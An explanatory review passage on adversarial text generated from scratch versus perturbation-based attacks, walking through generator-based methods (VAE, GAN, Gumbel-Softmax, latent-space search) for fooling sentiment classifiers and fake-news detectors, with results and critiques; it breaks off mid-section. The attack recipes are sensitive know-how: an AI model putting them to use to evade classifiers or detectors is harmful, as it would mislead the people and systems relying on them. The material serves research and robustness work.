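# Adversarial text generated from scratch, and how it is judged against the nearest real examples

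## What an adversarial text is when there is no original sentence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or searched for so that a machine learning model gets it wrong and a person gets it right. Spammers were using a version of the idea by 2004, adding harmless words to their messages to get them past filters. About ten years later, researchers found that deep neural networks for recognising images have a similar weakness. A change to a photograph that nobody can see may change the label the network gives it. With text, a common test case is the sentiment classifier, a model that takes a film review and outputs probabilities for the labels positive and negative. Developers train it on labelled reviews, such as the 50,000 in the IMDB dataset.

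One negative review from that dataset concerns a film of an Isabel Allende novel. The reviewer liked the novel, complains that the film changed everything, even the plot, and concludes that it "sucks". A classifier gave the review a 0.98 probability of being negative. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, then used a model to replace some of the words, so that "read the novel" became "love the book" and "liked" became "loved". The review still concluded that the film "sucks", and a human reader should still take it as negative, but the classifier now gave it a 0.94 probability of being positive. In such an attack, the original review is the source text and the model under attack is the target classifier. An attack that slightly changes a source text is a perturbation-based attack.

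An attacker can also create an adversarial text without starting from an existing one. Suppose that a text generator, set to write a negative review, produces this (invented) one: "Two hours of gorgeous scenery and a charming cast, and I still wanted my money back." Readers will call it negative. If the target classifier labels it positive, the review is an adversarial text, even though it is not a variant of an earlier text. Ren and colleagues argue for counting such texts as adversarial. The intended label is the class that the generator had to write, here negative, and the text is valid if human readers assign it that label. Unlike a changed review, a from-scratch adversarial text has no source whose label can be looked up.

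### The two definitions

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Examples*, put the difference between the two kinds of attack into a pair of definitions. They wrote them for images. Let $f$ be the target classifier, which assigns one of $K$ labels to every possible image. Let $o$ be an oracle, a stand-in for human judgement, which assigns labels only to the images in a smaller set $O$, those that look legitimate to people. Let $T$ be a collection of images from $O$, usually the test set. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

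$$A_p = \{x \in O \mid \exists x' \in T:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted ones are

$$A_u = \{x \in O \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

An image $x$ in the first set must lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a real image $x'$ that the classifier labels correctly. People must give both images the same label, and the classifier must give $x$ a different one. The distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel value, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the number of values that changed. For the second set, the classifier only has to label the image differently from how people do.

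$A_p$ is a subset of $A_u$, because every $x$ in $A_p$ is in $O$ and satisfies $o(x) \ne f(x)$, which is all that $A_u$ requires. $A_p$ only adds the conditions on $x'$. The reverse does not hold. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. An attacker may put stickers on an existing sign, or may manufacture a new one, with a different font and a smaller size, that drivers still recognise but the classifier does not. The new sign need not be close to any sign in the test set, so it can belong to $A_u$ without belonging to $A_p$.

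The second definition includes ordinary test errors. If a classifier gets a test image wrong, then $o(x) \ne f(x)$ and the image is in $A_u$, even if there is no attacker. (The image cannot serve as its own $x'$ in the first definition, because the classifier has to be right about $x'$. It enters $A_p$ only if the classifier correctly labels some other test image within $\epsilon$ of it.) An attack therefore differs from an accident in how the input was obtained. Song and colleagues search a generative model for images that the classifier gets wrong, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) counts even simple guess-and-check as a method of attack. A single misclassified review is not enough to tell an attack from an accident, because an attack has to provide a way of producing such reviews on demand.

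The oracle is an idealization, so experiments use a panel of people instead. Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority vote. Workers could also press a button if an image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers submit pictures of birds or bicycles, and an attack counts only if all the judges agree on what the picture shows. The choice of voting rule affects what $O$ contains. For example, an ironic review that four out of five readers call negative has a label under the majority rule but not under the unanimous one.

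Fooling inputs lie outside $O$, so they belong to neither set. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random images, altered them over many generations and kept those that scored highest. People see television static or abstract patterns in the results, but the classifiers label many of them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found the counterpart in text. They gave a question-answering model a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" They then removed the words that mattered least to the model, one at a time, until only "did" remained. The model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered questions shortened this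 way, their score for overlap with the right answer fell to 31.72, from 80.58 on the full questions.

Feng and colleagues call these inputs rubbish examples. They reveal a fault in the model, which is confident when there is no ground for any answer. But the model's output does not contradict a human reading, because there is none. This matters for text generators, which can easily produce garbled sentences. A classifier that labels a garbled sentence "positive" has not made the kind of mistake that the definitions describe.

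### Why a small distance means less in text

Applying the first definition to text requires a distance between a text and its source, and a reason to think that a small distance doesn't change the label. Images have both, because a pixel is a number and an attacker can raise it by an amount too small to see. *Silent Guardian* (2023), which uses adversarial examples to protect text, identifies two obstacles for text: the space of texts is discrete, and a distance on it is difficult to define.

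Text is discrete, meaning that there is nothing between one word and the next. An attack on images can compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change would most increase the classifier's error, and take a small step that way. No sentence lies a small step from "skip the film" in this sense. In the usual workaround, described by Ren and colleagues, the attack shifts the vector of numbers that represents a word inside the model, then looks for the real word whose vector is nearest to the shifted one. The size of the final change depends on which words have vectors nearby. For models that handle pictures and text together, *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for not learning one perturbation that works on every text, as one can for images, and uses trigger words instead.

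*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. In its example, changing "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" is enough to alter the sentiment that a classifier predicts. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes character-level changes as often imperceptible to readers, and a hurried reader may well miss a swapped letter. But anyone who compares the two strings side by side will find it, whereas someone comparing two images may not notice a well-made change.

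The more serious problem is that the number of edits is a poor guide to whether a text has kept its meaning. Morris and colleagues take Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" and replace "summer's" with "winter's", which changes the meaning with a single word. They also show a version with scrambled letters and with digits in place of some letters, as in "5umm3r's". Many of its characters have been edited, but people can still read it as the same line.

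Perturbation-based attacks therefore use other constraints in place of $\epsilon$. Morris and colleagues sort these constraints into four groups, which require the new text to keep the meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the source in its characters, and not look tampered with. The constraint on meaning stands in for the condition $o(x') = o(x)$. This is usually reasonable, but if the task is, for example, to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label.

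Attacks presented as respecting these constraints often do not. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes had preserved the meaning, and set an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. Two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70. TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that changes its answer from positive to negative after that edit is arguably right. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints until people on average agreed that the meaning had survived, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A source text therefore guarantees the label less reliably than the definition for images suggests. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still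 describes language models as vulnerable, with edits to characters, words and tokens (the units into which a model splits text) making up a large share of the known attacks.

### Distances between finished texts

Because counting edits works badly, researchers instead measure the distance between feature vectors. A feature vector is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, produces from a text of any length. The space of these vectors is called the feature space. If training succeeds, texts with similar content have vectors that are close together in this space.

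Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per text, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let review $a$ have the vector (3, 4), review $b$ the vector (4, 3) and review $c$ the vector (−4, 3). The Euclidean distance from $a$ to $b$ is √2, about 1.41, and from $a$ to $c$ it is √50, about 7.07. Many studies of text instead use cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of the vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For $a$ and $b$ this gives 24/25, or 0.96, and for $a$ and $c$ it gives 0. On either measure, $b$ is the nearest neighbour of $a$. The same measures can be used to find the members of a reference set, a collection of real texts, that are closest to any new text, including one that has no source. These members are the new text's reference neighbourhood.

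How well such distances track meaning depends on the encoder. Morris and colleagues cite a standard benchmark of sentence similarity on which the Universal Sentence Encoder reaches a correlation of 0.782 and a version of the language model BERT tuned for the task reaches 0.865. These correlations are good but leave room for error. The errors matter most when two sentences are very similar, because sentences that differ in one decisive word share nearly everything else. To bring the attack into line with human judgement, Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum similarity to 0.98 between sentence vectors and to 0.9 between the vectors of swapped words.

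### Latent spaces and the models that write from them

Generating a text from scratch requires the opposite operation, turning a vector into a text. A generative model's latent space is the space of vectors from which it produces texts.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is one such model. An ordinary autoencoder joins an encoder, which compresses a text into a short vector $z$, to a decoder, which writes a text from $z$; training adjusts both until the output reproduces the input. Nothing in this obliges the points between the known vectors to stand for sensible sentences. The encoder of a VAE outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ in place of a single point, and the model computes $z = \mu + \sigma \circ \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Training minimises

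$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term is small when the decoder gives a high probability to the original text $x$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, measures how far the encoder's distribution of vectors for $x$ is from the standard Gaussian $p(z)$. Without this term, Ren and colleagues explain, the distribution's spread would shrink to almost nothing. After training, one can generate a new text without the encoder by drawing a random $z$ from the Gaussian and decoding it. To control the text's class, Ren and colleagues also give the decoder a vector representing the intended label.

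Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, applied the VAE to whole sentences and showed that points on a path between two known sentences in the latent space can be decoded into new, coherent sentences. *Optimus* (2020), a larger model of the same type, decodes "the children are playing in the playground" halfway between "the little girl plays with the toys" and "there are children watching a train". An ordinary autoencoder on the same path produces one sentence about a playhouse three times and then jumps to the end. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) also reports smoother paths for the VAE than for the ordinary autoencoder. Small steps are therefore possible in a latent space, though not in the space of words. But a small step may still change the label, since the sentiment has to change somewhere between a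 positive review and a negative one.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) gets its realism from a contest between two networks, which *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) sets out as a two-player game. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample. The discriminator $D$ receives real and generated samples and outputs the probability that a sample is real. The two train against each other on

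$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Updates to $D$ raise this value by separating real samples from generated ones, and updates to $G$ lower it by producing samples that $D$ scores as real. In the ideal case, training ends when $D$ cannot tell the two apart. Gradients do not pass through the discrete choice of a word, so Ren and colleagues replace that choice with a smooth approximation during training. The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) refers to the contest between $G$ and $D$, so a GAN's output need not mislead any other classifier.

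An attacker picks points in the latent space to produce texts, whereas the feature space is used to compare existing texts, whether a person or a model wrote them. The two spaces are easy to confuse, especially with a VAE, whose encoder can map a finished text back to a latent vector. The encoder used for the comparison can be a separate network from another source. With a basic GAN it has to be, because the generator only maps latent vectors to texts and can't map texts back.

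### The name "unrestricted"

Adversarial examples without a source have several names in the literature. Song and colleagues first called theirs "generative adversarial examples", then changed this to "unrestricted adversarial examples" because the first name was likely to cause confusion with AdvGAN, the method Xiao, Li and colleagues presented in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). AdvGAN uses a GAN whose generator takes an existing image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, with a penalty if the perturbation exceeds a set size. The method adds this perturbation to the image, so the result, $x + G(x)$, is still a perturbation-based example.

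Brown and colleagues used "unrestricted" at about the same time for their contest, and the word has stayed in use. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) uses it for an image competition. Ren and colleagues write of "unrestricted adversarial text generation", by which they mean that a generator writes texts from scratch. The word has a broader meaning in the contest of Brown and colleagues, where an attacker may submit any unambiguous picture, including a photograph with a few altered pixels. This broader meaning agrees with the formal definition, in which $A_u$ contains $A_p$.

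## Training a generator to write texts that a classifier gets wrong

The definition of $A_u$ specifies which inputs are adversarial, but not how to find them. An attacker with a source text can change its words until the classifier's output flips, but an attacker without one needs a model that produces inputs of a chosen class and a way to steer it towards inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), the later version of *Generative Adversarial Examples*, did this for images by searching the latent space of an already trained generator. Ren and colleagues instead retrained the generator itself to produce adversarial text.

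### Searching for misclassified images

The image generator is an AC-GAN, a GAN with two additions. Its generator $g$ receives a class label $y$ along with the noise vector $z$, so an attacker can request a particular class, such as a handwritten 3. An auxiliary classifier $c$ learns to label both real and generated pictures, and the generator's loss rises when $c$ assigns a generated picture to a class other than the one requested. Song and colleagues trained the AC-GAN on all their images, including the test images, because they assumed that attackers can collect plenty of pictures.

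During the attack the generator's weights stay fixed and only $z$ changes. The aim is a picture that people assign to the class $y_{\text{source}}$ and the target classifier $f$ assigns to $y_{\text{target}}$. The search begins at a random vector $z^0$ and minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\}$$

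$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})).$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident of the wrong label. $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the search near its starting point by penalizing any movement beyond $\epsilon$ in each of the $m$ entries of $z$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, an entry that moves by 0.3 adds 0.2 to the sum. The main purpose of this term is variety, because without it the search might end at the same picture for a class every time. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident of the intended class. The auxiliary classifier substitutes for a human reader, which makes sense only if $c$ and $f$ tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesize.

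They also suggest why such a search should succeed. If the classifier's score changes almost linearly with $z$, shifting every entry slightly in whichever direction raises the score has an effect that adds up over all $m$ entries. When $m$ is large, the total can be enough to change the label. Researchers had already explained pixel perturbations in the same way.

For each digit in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten numerals, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures that the classifier got wrong. Because these pictures were not altered copies of labelled images, crowd workers had to confirm which digit each one showed. The reported success rate is the share of pictures that a majority of workers assigned to the intended digit. Since every picture already fooled the classifier, this rate measures only how often the intended label was valid. Against a defence by Kolter and Wong, it was 88.8%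 overall, ranging from 57.3% for the digit 1 to 96.3% for the digit 8.

That defence comes with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the classifier's answer on a particular image. It certifies 94.2% of the MNIST test images against perturbations of up to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation-based attack within that limit can succeed on at most 5.8% of them. Song and colleagues point out that the 88.8% success rate does not contradict the proof, because they consider a different threat model. The certificate covers small regions around existing images, and the generated digits can fall outside all of them.

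Song and colleagues also raised the limit on perturbation size until an ordinary perturbation-based attack succeeded about as often as their generated images. They then showed workers an adversarial image next to a real one and asked which was artificial. With another certified defence as the target, workers picked out 92.9% of the perturbed images and 76.8% of the generated ones. The generated digits looked more natural, but workers still identified them more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

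The images also worked mainly against the classifier that Song and colleagues had used to find them. Of the images made to mislead one MNIST classifier with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), 85.2% were both valid and misclassified. A standard network of a different design classified 92.7% of the valid images correctly. The most vulnerable of the other classifiers misclassified 22.9% of them.

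### A generator for reviews

Ren and colleagues train the generator, adjusting its weights until a random $z$ usually decodes into an adversarial text. This avoids the new search that Song and colleagues have to run for every image.

The generator is a VAE whose encoder and decoder are gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU processes a text one word at a time and carries a vector called the hidden state from each word to the next. The encoder represents each word as a vector from a table that is adjusted during training. After the last word, two linear layers convert the hidden state into the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the distribution from which the model draws $z$.

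A second table holds one vector $c_k$, the class embedding, for each class $y_k$. The model joins the intended label's $c_k$ to $z$, passes the result through a linear layer and uses the output as the decoder's first hidden state. The decoder then computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position in the text.

A decoder of this kind tends to ignore $z$. During training, it receives the real words up to a given position and predicts the next one. After "a complete waste of", it can predict "time" without any information about the rest of the review. It can therefore do fairly well as a plain language model, and $z$ then carries no information. This failure is usually called KL vanishing, because the KL term of the VAE loss drops to almost zero.

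Ren and colleagues use two remedies. KL annealing gradually raises the weight $\alpha$ of the KL term from 0 to 1. The model starts out as an ordinary autoencoder, which can store information in $z$ without penalty, and only later has to keep its latent vectors close to the standard Gaussian. Word dropout randomly removes some of the words that the decoder receives, so that it needs $z$ to fill the gaps. Generation from scratch depends on these remedies because the finished decoder chooses its words by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step and involves no randomness. If the decoder ignored $z$, it would write the same review for a given class every time.

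### Getting a gradient through discrete words

The attack itself is a further loss term. Let $y_k$ be the intended label and $y_t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants from the target classifier. With only positive and negative to choose from, $y_t$ is simply the opposite of $y_k$. The adversarial loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\mathbb{E}[\log P_{target}(y_t)],$$

where $P_{target}(y_t)$ is the probability that the target classifier gives to the wrong label. If the generator writes an intended negative review and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.02, the loss on that review is 3.91. At a probability of 0.94 it is 0.06.

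Lowering this loss requires calculating how each decoder weight affects the classifier's output. This is impossible if the decoder picks the most probable word at each position, because a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the gradient is zero. When a slight change does affect the choice, it abruptly replaces one word with another.

The Gumbel-Softmax technique replaces the choice with a blend. In its standard form, a word with probability $\pi_k$ gets the weight

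$$\tilde{O}_k = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_k + g_k)/t)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/t)},$$

where $g_k$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $t$ is a temperature. Suppose the decoder gives "dull" a probability of 0.6, "slow" 0.3 and "fun" 0.1, and leave the noise aside. A temperature of 1 keeps these values as the weights. A temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0.1 "dull" has over 99.9% of the weight. The target classifier then receives the weighted average of the three word vectors in place of the vector of a single word. Because this average varies smoothly with the decoder's probabilities, the gradient can pass through it. The price is that, during training, the classifier responds to mixtures that correspond to no real word. A low temperature makes the mixtures more like single words.

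### Keeping the intended label

The VAE loss rewards the generator for reproducing a real review, and the adversarial loss rewards it for making the classifier answer wrongly. The generator can easily satisfy both by copying most of a positive review and inserting a few words such as "bad", so that the classifier labels a review meant to be positive as negative. But a human reader may also call the review negative, in which case the classifier has made no mistake.

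Ren and colleagues therefore add a discriminator $D_k$ for each class. It receives real reviews $x$ of class $y_k$ and generated texts $x'$ with the same intended label, and training adjusts it to increase

$$\mathcal{L}_{disc}^k = \mathbb{E}[\log D_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D_k(x'))],$$

while the generator's updates lower the same quantity. A single discriminator for all reviews would not serve the purpose, because a fluent negative review would look real to it even if the intended label was positive. The discriminator for positive reviews has only real positive reviews to compare with, so a "positive" text full of complaints stands out. Each discriminator is a small feed-forward network, and Gumbel-Softmax again carries the gradient from it to the generator.

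The generator minimises the sum of all these terms,

$$\mathcal{L}_{joint} = \mathcal{L}_{VAE} + \phi\,\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \sum_k \mathcal{L}_{disc}^k.$$

(The printed sum leaves out the first class, probably by mistake, since the training procedure updates a discriminator for every class.) The weight $\phi$ controls how much the attack counts relative to realism.

Training starts with the VAE alone, on the labelled reviews. By the end of this stage, the target classifier is also fully trained, and its weights stay fixed from then on. In each round that follows, the generator takes a batch of real reviews from every class and rewrites them under their own labels. The discriminators' weights are updated first, then the generator's, and the rounds continue until the losses settle. This is a white-box attack, because computing the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ requires the target classifier's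 weights.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the encoder, the discriminators or the target classifier. The decoder turns a random $z$ and a class embedding into a new text in about 0.014 seconds, and can in principle produce an unlimited number of texts. Training the generator still requires real labelled reviews, but no generated text is based on a particular review.

With the encoder, the same model can also rewrite a given review, which is how Ren and colleagues produced the altered Isabel Allende review. Its rewrites changed the classifier's answer on 87.1% of reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, a film-review site, and on 92.8% of those from IMDB. TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or swaps in synonyms, reached 85.1% and 90.5%. These figures count only changed answers, and Ren and colleagues report no human check of whether the rewritten reviews kept their meaning. In one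 example, the generator's changes included replacing "are good" with "is magnificent" in a sentence about two actors, which made the praise stronger but the grammar wrong. The classifier went from 0.95 positive to 0.68 negative.

### How often the generated reviews succeed

The target in all these experiments is TextCNN, a convolutional network for classifying sentences. Ren and colleagues chose it because it is fast and common in industry. The Rotten Tomatoes dataset has 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative reviews, and the IMDB dataset has more reviews, which are also longer. For each value of $\phi$, Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 texts from scratch and counted those to which the classifier did not assign the intended label.

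With $\phi$ at 0, the generator is a plain VAE with no adversarial loss and no discriminators. The classifier still disagreed with the intended label on 10.3% of the VAE's texts for Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% for IMDB. Some of these disagreements must be the generator's errors, because its texts do not always match the intended label. Ren and colleagues say that the plain VAE's adversarial examples are more likely to be neutral in tone. Raising $\phi$ increases the success rate but makes the texts less fluent.

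To find out what the discriminators contribute, Ren and colleagues also trained the generator without them.

| Dataset | Discriminators | Attack success rate | Validity | Reported "perplexity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% | 2.79 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% | 7.32 |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% | 2.88 |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% | 7.41 |

The generator without discriminators has a slightly higher success rate, but its reviews are hardly ever valid. This may be because it inserts words of the opposite sentiment. The classifier often labels such a review correctly, and the attack counts as a success only because the intended label is wrong. An attack that generates texts from scratch can therefore have a very high success rate even when it has mostly failed.

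Ren and colleagues tested variety by comparing 4-grams, sequences of four consecutive words, in a million generated texts. On average, fewer than 18% of a text's 4-grams also occurred in the training data, so the generator was not just copying reviews. They counted a text as unique if no other generated text contained 80% or more of its 4-grams, and more than 70% of the texts were unique by this measure. Up to 30% were close copies of another generated text, which qualifies the claim of an unlimited supply. The test also does not measure whether a new combination of words makes sense, since scrambling a review would also produce unseen 4-grams. Ren and colleagues do not give a figure for real reviews outside the training data, which would have helped in judging the 18%.

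The generated texts can also be used to train the classifier. Ren and colleagues added 4,000 of them to the Rotten Tomatoes training set and 8,000 to the IMDB one, then tested the retrained classifier on further texts from the same generator. Accuracy on these rose from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy on the ordinary test reviews stayed about the same. On Rotten Tomatoes, training on from-scratch texts protected the classifier about as well as training on rewritten reviews, and the from-scratch texts were more fluent. There are only so many reviews to rewrite, so getting enough adversarial examples from them requires a higher $\phi$, which makes the writing worse.

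This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the new test texts came from the same generator as the new training texts, and Ren and colleagues did not train a second generator against the improved classifier. Human readers agreed with about three quarters of the intended labels, while the retrained classifier agreed with over nine tenths, though on a different sample. The gap suggests that the classifier learned some patterns in this generator's texts that have little to do with sentiment.

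### Validity, fluency and the choice of target

Ren and colleagues measured validity by checking 100 texts per setting by hand. With that sample, an observed 75% is compatible with a true rate of about 67% to 83%. The difference between 75% and 73% could easily be chance, but the drop to 15% without discriminators is far too large for that. Song and colleagues had five outside workers vote on each image, whereas Ren and colleagues do not say how many people judged each text, whether the judges knew the intended label, or how often they agreed.

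It is also unclear what the 75% measures. Ren and colleagues describe a valid adversarial text as one that humans assign to the intended class and the target classifier assigns to another. If they applied this description literally, the 75% is the share of texts that work as attacks. If the judges checked only whether each text matched its label, the share that work may be lower.

Ren and colleagues found that the plain VAE had much lower validity than the full method, which favours the literal reading. If validity requires the classifier to make a mistake, the plain VAE must score low because it causes few mistakes. But its neutral-sounding reviews could also have scored badly if validity depended only on the label, so the question remains open.

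The "perplexity" column has to be converted before it can be compared with other work. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. To calculate it, one averages the negative logarithm of each word's probability and then raises the base of the logarithm to that average. The formula Ren and colleagues print stops at the average. If they used natural logarithms, their 2.79 corresponds to a perplexity of about 16, and the 7.32 without discriminators to about 1,500. In that case, the discriminators matter much more for fluency than one would think from the printed numbers.

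The language model that produced these scores was trained on the same film reviews as the generator, so a low score shows that a text resembles those reviews word by word, but not that it makes sense as a whole. Beam search also tends to lower the score, because it favours probable word sequences.

Finally, the success rates apply to one small classifier, TextCNN, whose weights the attacker had. TextCNN dates from 2014, and much larger pretrained models are now the usual choice for classifying text. Ren and colleagues did not test their generated reviews on any other classifier. Most of Song and colleagues' images failed against classifiers other than the one they had attacked, so the reviews may also transfer poorly.

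### What later work took up

The closest parallel, *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020), appeared in the same year and attacked fake-news detectors that classify an article using both its text and its readers' comments. Its generator writes a comment from the article and a noise vector, which the attacker then posts under the article to change the detector's prediction. For an article about why Hollywood no longer cast Renée Zellweger, it produced "why do we need to ruin this season".

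Le and colleagues share much of their design with Ren and colleagues, including a loss from the target detector, a discriminator for realism and Gumbel-Softmax to carry the gradients. They add a loss that keeps the comments close to the topic of the headlines. Finding the correct label is much easier here, because the detector classifies the article, and a new comment does not change whether the article is true. Le and colleagues can therefore use the article's known label without asking people to judge what the comment means.

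Their experiments also show a trade-off between attack success and realism. On the GossipCop dataset of celebrity news, the generator made the detector misclassify 98.1% of the articles it would otherwise have got right. Removing the losses for realism and topic raised this figure to 98.6%, and on PHEME, a dataset of rumours, from 96.6% to 100%. Le and colleagues observed that when a generator was trained on the attack alone, its writing soon got worse and it ended up repeating a few words.

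They also tested whether comments from a generator trained against one detector would fool others. Five other detectors gave the wrong verdict in 87.6% to 96.3% of cases on GossipCop and 76.0% to 89.3% on PHEME, far higher than the rates for the images of Song and colleagues. However, all the detectors had learned from the same data, and the attack was tested on articles that had no other comments yet. In a small study with 120 responses, people shown a generated comment beside a human one identified the generated one 54% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

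Later papers cite Ren and colleagues' method but do not seem to have repeated its experiments. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists what is evidently the same method as a defence, under adversarial training with GANs. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues write that few researchers, Ren and colleagues among them, have pursued attacks with GANs and autoencoders, probably because training is difficult. In an earlier attempt by Wong in 2017, generators kept producing the same outputs, drifted away from the intended meaning or scored well without doing the task.

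Roth and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by starting from a version of T5, a large pretrained language model, that already paraphrases sentences. They reward it when a paraphrase lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and passes a set of automatic checks. The model still learned shortcuts, such as producing very short sentences or softening a sentence by adding "however" at the beginning or end, and Roth and colleagues had to write extra rules against both. Their attack is also perturbation-based, and one of its checks uses a separate model to estimate whether the paraphrase contradicts the original sentence. That check can't be applied to a text generated from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

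Other attacks also use a VAE, but to alter existing sentences rather than write from scratch. *AdvExpander* (2020) uses one to write modifying phrases, which it inserts into a real sentence. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) searches for variants of an original sentence using Optimus, a VAE whose larger Transformer networks write more fluently than the GRUs used by Ren and colleagues.

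Later work on images followed the approach of Song and colleagues but used a diffusion model as the generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. *AdvDiff* (2023) nudges each step towards a wrong label, and argues that GANs are too sensitive to small changes in $z$. According to *VENOM* (2025), diffusion models now lead in this field because they are more stable than GANs and produce better images. Diffusion attacks on text are much less common. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogue eighteen papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers and four on attacks against text and language models.

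## Searching a generator's latent space around a real sentence

An attack can also use a text generator to alter a real sentence. It computes the sentence's latent vector, moves that vector a little and decodes the result into a new sentence. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) proposed this method for both images and text, because word-by-word changes often leave a sentence ungrammatical. The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the target classifier's outputs and not its weights. The image search of Song and colleagues starts from a random latent vector instead of the vector of a real example.

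### From a sentence to a latent vector and back

A basic GAN can't turn a text back into a latent vector, so the attack needs an extra network to do it. For text, Zhao and colleagues start from the adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE), which places a GAN inside an autoencoder. The encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and the decoder, an LSTM (a recurrent network similar to a GRU), turns the code back into text. The generator learns to turn random Gaussian vectors of 100 numbers into codes that resemble those of real sentences. A critic scores both kinds of code, and training the generator narrows the gap between their average scores. The codes are continuous, so the gradient reaches the generator without the Gumbel-Softmax blend that Ren and colleagues needed.

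The extra network, the inverter, maps a code to a latent vector of 100 numbers. It trains after the other networks, on a loss with two parts. The first measures how much a real sentence's code changes after passing through the inverter and then the generator. The second measures how far random Gaussian vectors depart from the Gaussian distribution after passing through the generator and then the inverter. The training sentences have up to ten words each and come from SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 English sentence pairs.

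Let $I(x)$ be the latent vector of a sentence $x$, and let $G(z)$ be the sentence that the model writes from a latent vector $z$. Zhao and colleagues define the natural adversarial example for $x$ as

$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \ \text{ such that } \ f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x).$$

In words, it is the sentence decoded from the nearest latent vector whose text changes the classifier's prediction. Unlike the definition of $A_p$, this one doesn't require people to give the old and new inputs the same label, or the classifier to be right about the old one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume a small enough move keeps the class the same.

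### Two random searches

Without gradients, the attack has to look for $z^*$ by trial and error. The simpler method, iterative stochastic search, samples 100 random vectors at distances between 0 and 0.01 from $I(x)$, decodes each one into a candidate, and queries the classifier. If no candidate changes the prediction, the next round samples distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. The search stops at the first round with a success and returns the success closest to $I(x)$. It would therefore not reach an example at a distance of 0.125 until the thirteenth round.

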